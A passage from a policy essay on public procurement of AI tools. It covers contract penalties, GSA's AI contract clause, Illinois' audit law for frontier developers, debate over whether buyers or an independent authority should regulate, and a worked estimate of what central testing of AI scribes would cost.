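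Penalties can discourage vendors from lying. M-26-04 asks agencies to describe its requirements in contracts as "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. That wording may also help the government in court. Under the False Claims Act, the law behind the eClinicalWorks settlement, a company that lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fixed penalty for each false claim.

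If a court measured an agency's loss by the price it paid, damages of three times the loss would deter little when the agency bought a chatbot for 42 cents. The fixed penalties and the loss of future sales would matter more. For very cheap products, a contract that sets the compensation for a false test result in advance would be a better deterrent.

The keepers of a list also need to know when a product has failed. GSA's new clause requires contractors to report a material violation of its terms within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors have an incentive to decide that a problem wasn't material, so buyers and users should be able to report failures directly.

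Removing a product after an incident protects future buyers, but existing buyers need to know the reason to decide what to do. In June, GSA's draft clause let the government suspend a language model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final version, Will reported, lets it suspend a model at any time. This gives officials more freedom in an emergency, but it makes a suspension weaker evidence about safety because the government no longer has to connect it to performance. To avoid the confusion that a removal like Anthropic's could cause, a list should record whether a product left because of a failed test, an incident, a legal dispute or the vendor's own choice.

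### Audits outside purchasing

Another option is to require all developers, including those that don't sell to the government, to prove that they manage risks. Illinois will be the first US state to require this of some developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need an outside audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

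Each company must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, such as its AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. Cooley (2026), a law firm, called this a move from describing how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

The audits will be useful, but they cover the company's handling of extreme risks and won't measure how well a product performs an ordinary task. The officer in West Yorkshire couldn't use them to find out whether a scribe confuses "did" with "didn't". An auditor might also find full compliance with a weak framework, since the company writes its own. If an approval list added "independently audited" beside a chatbot's name, buyers could easily make the same mistake about the audit that they now make about the list.

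The law only partly addresses the auditor's conflict of interest. It bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to an overview of the Act by Carahsoft, which resells software to governments. But the developer still hires the auditor (DLA Piper, 2026), the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

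The fines are small for companies of this size. They reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a company might worry more about a damaging audit report.

The rule may also take effect before there are enough people to carry it out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the field had about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise. Illinois may not enforce the audits itself for long. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process for the state to accept federal requirements in place of its own if they are at least equivalent.

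### Whether buyers should regulate AI

Most of these remedies give public buyers more work, and some scholars think buyers are the wrong people to do it. Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law at the University of Bristol, argues that purchasing contracts are a poor substitute for regulation. Buyers often lack the skill to set technical standards, so they tend to borrow industry's, which lets vendors shape the rules that are supposed to bind them. A public body that hopes a tool will save money also has a reason to judge it leniently. Sanchez-Graells would have an independent authority decide whether public bodies may use an AI system.

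The interviews with American cities and English councils mostly support the diagnosis, but they can't show that an independent authority would do better. FedRAMP was fairly independent of the agencies that used GCC High, but the agencies' dependence on the product still influenced FedRAMP's decision.

The main argument for using purchasing is speed. GSA introduced its AI clause by changing its own policy, so contracting officers could use it at once, and formal rulemaking will come later. A buyer can also use a contract to get access to a product, while a regulator might need a new law to get the same access. For general chatbots, buyers may be the only ones in a position to make demands for now.

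Speed is also a risk, because a government can use its buying power for political purposes as quickly as for safety. The assessments that GSA's clause allows can also cover "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) quoted Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worried that officials could call content "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that even the duty to prioritise accuracy left officials some room to pressure a vendor, but said that the final clause left less room for this than the earlier drafts did.

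A model might fail an assessment under such a clause because it invents facts or because an official disliked its answer about a president. Buyers elsewhere couldn't tell which unless the government published the test. This is a strong reason to let an independent body set and run the central tests, while buyers decide whether a tool suits their own work and use their contracts to enforce access, notice of changes and compensation. M-25-22 and GSA's clause already contain many of the contract terms this would need, but a tester that neither the vendor nor the buying agency controls is still missing.

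### What central testing would cost

Testing a product once for everyone can save a lot of work. Suppose 50 councils want the same scribe and a thorough test takes 200 hours. If each council runs its own test, they spend 10,000 hours in total. If a central laboratory spends 600 hours on a better test and each council adds 20 hours of local checks, the total is 1,600 hours. The central test saves time once at least four councils want the product.

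The saving depends heavily on how many products the laboratory tests. NHS England's registry has 30 suppliers. If the laboratory spent 600 hours on each of 30 scribes and the 50 councils bought one each, the total would be 19,000 hours, almost twice what the councils would have spent alone. At 600 hours per product, the central scheme would save time only if it covered fewer than 15.

Using the same test materials for every product would also reduce the work. Most of the work is probably recording realistic conversations and writing correct notes to compare with the tools' versions. If preparing these materials took 500 hours and testing each product took another 100, the laboratory could test all 30 in 3,500 hours.

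| Arrangement for 50 councils | Central hours | Local hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each council fully tests the one scribe it wants | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Central test of one scribe, with short local checks | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Separate central tests of 30 scribes, with short local checks | 18,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Central tests of 30 scribes with shared recordings, and short local checks | 3,500 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
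| Each council spends 10 hours looking at a demonstration | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The last row may be closest to what happens now. Few councils can spare 200 hours to test one tool, and many have nobody who could run the test. Compared with a 10-hour look at a demonstration, the shared scheme would take an extra 4,000 hours across the 50 councils and the laboratory. It should therefore be judged mainly as a way to give councils assurance they don't have, and only sometimes as a way to save money.

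Even 20 hours could be too much for a council with one procurement officer. Neighbouring councils could run the local checks together, since their residents have similar accents and their social workers do similar jobs. A very small buyer could also use a tool only in the settings where it passed the central test. Neither option works if the tool's settings differ a lot between councils, as the settings of health record systems did between American hospitals.

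Small vendors also have reason to worry about the cost. At £60 an hour, a separate 600-hour test would cost £36,000, which is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns £5 million but 18% for a start-up that earns £200,000. In comments on GSA's draft clause, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased introduction and warned that compliance could be disproportionately burdensome. Large companies also benefit most from being first on a list that others copy.

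Small companies are already less visible in some of the government's largest AI deals. OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating discounts directly with technology companies on behalf of every agency. It did not sign its first direct contract with a small business, a Maryland firm called (US)AI, until October 2026, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026). No accuracy test was compulsory before then, so testing can't be the only obstacle. Small businesses could still sell through the Schedule and resellers during that time.

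If the government pays for the central test, vendors pay no fee and lose their hold over the tester. The rules for Qualified Products Lists allow a narrower version of this, letting an agency pay to test a small company's product when it expects the extra competition to save the agency money. A list could also keep untested products eligible, clearly marked as untested, so that a start-up can win its first customers while it waits for a test.

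The most serious objection is that a better label will make buyers more careless. In the Bayes example, though, a good central test left buyers almost as safe as full local trials would have, even if they all stopped checking. If every buyer also ran a short check that caught a third of the remaining unsafe tools, the number of unsafe tools going into use would fall from 12.5 in every 100 to 8.3.

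An independent test can mislead buyers if it doesn't cover their intended use. If the laboratory had tested the tools only in quiet offices, and performance there was unrelated to performance in people's homes, 30 of every 100 listed tools would still be unsafe for home visits. Buyers who saw "independently tested" and dropped their own trials would put all 30 into use. A strong label is therefore safest when it names the use the tester examined and the buyer must record a test of her own use before completing the purchase.
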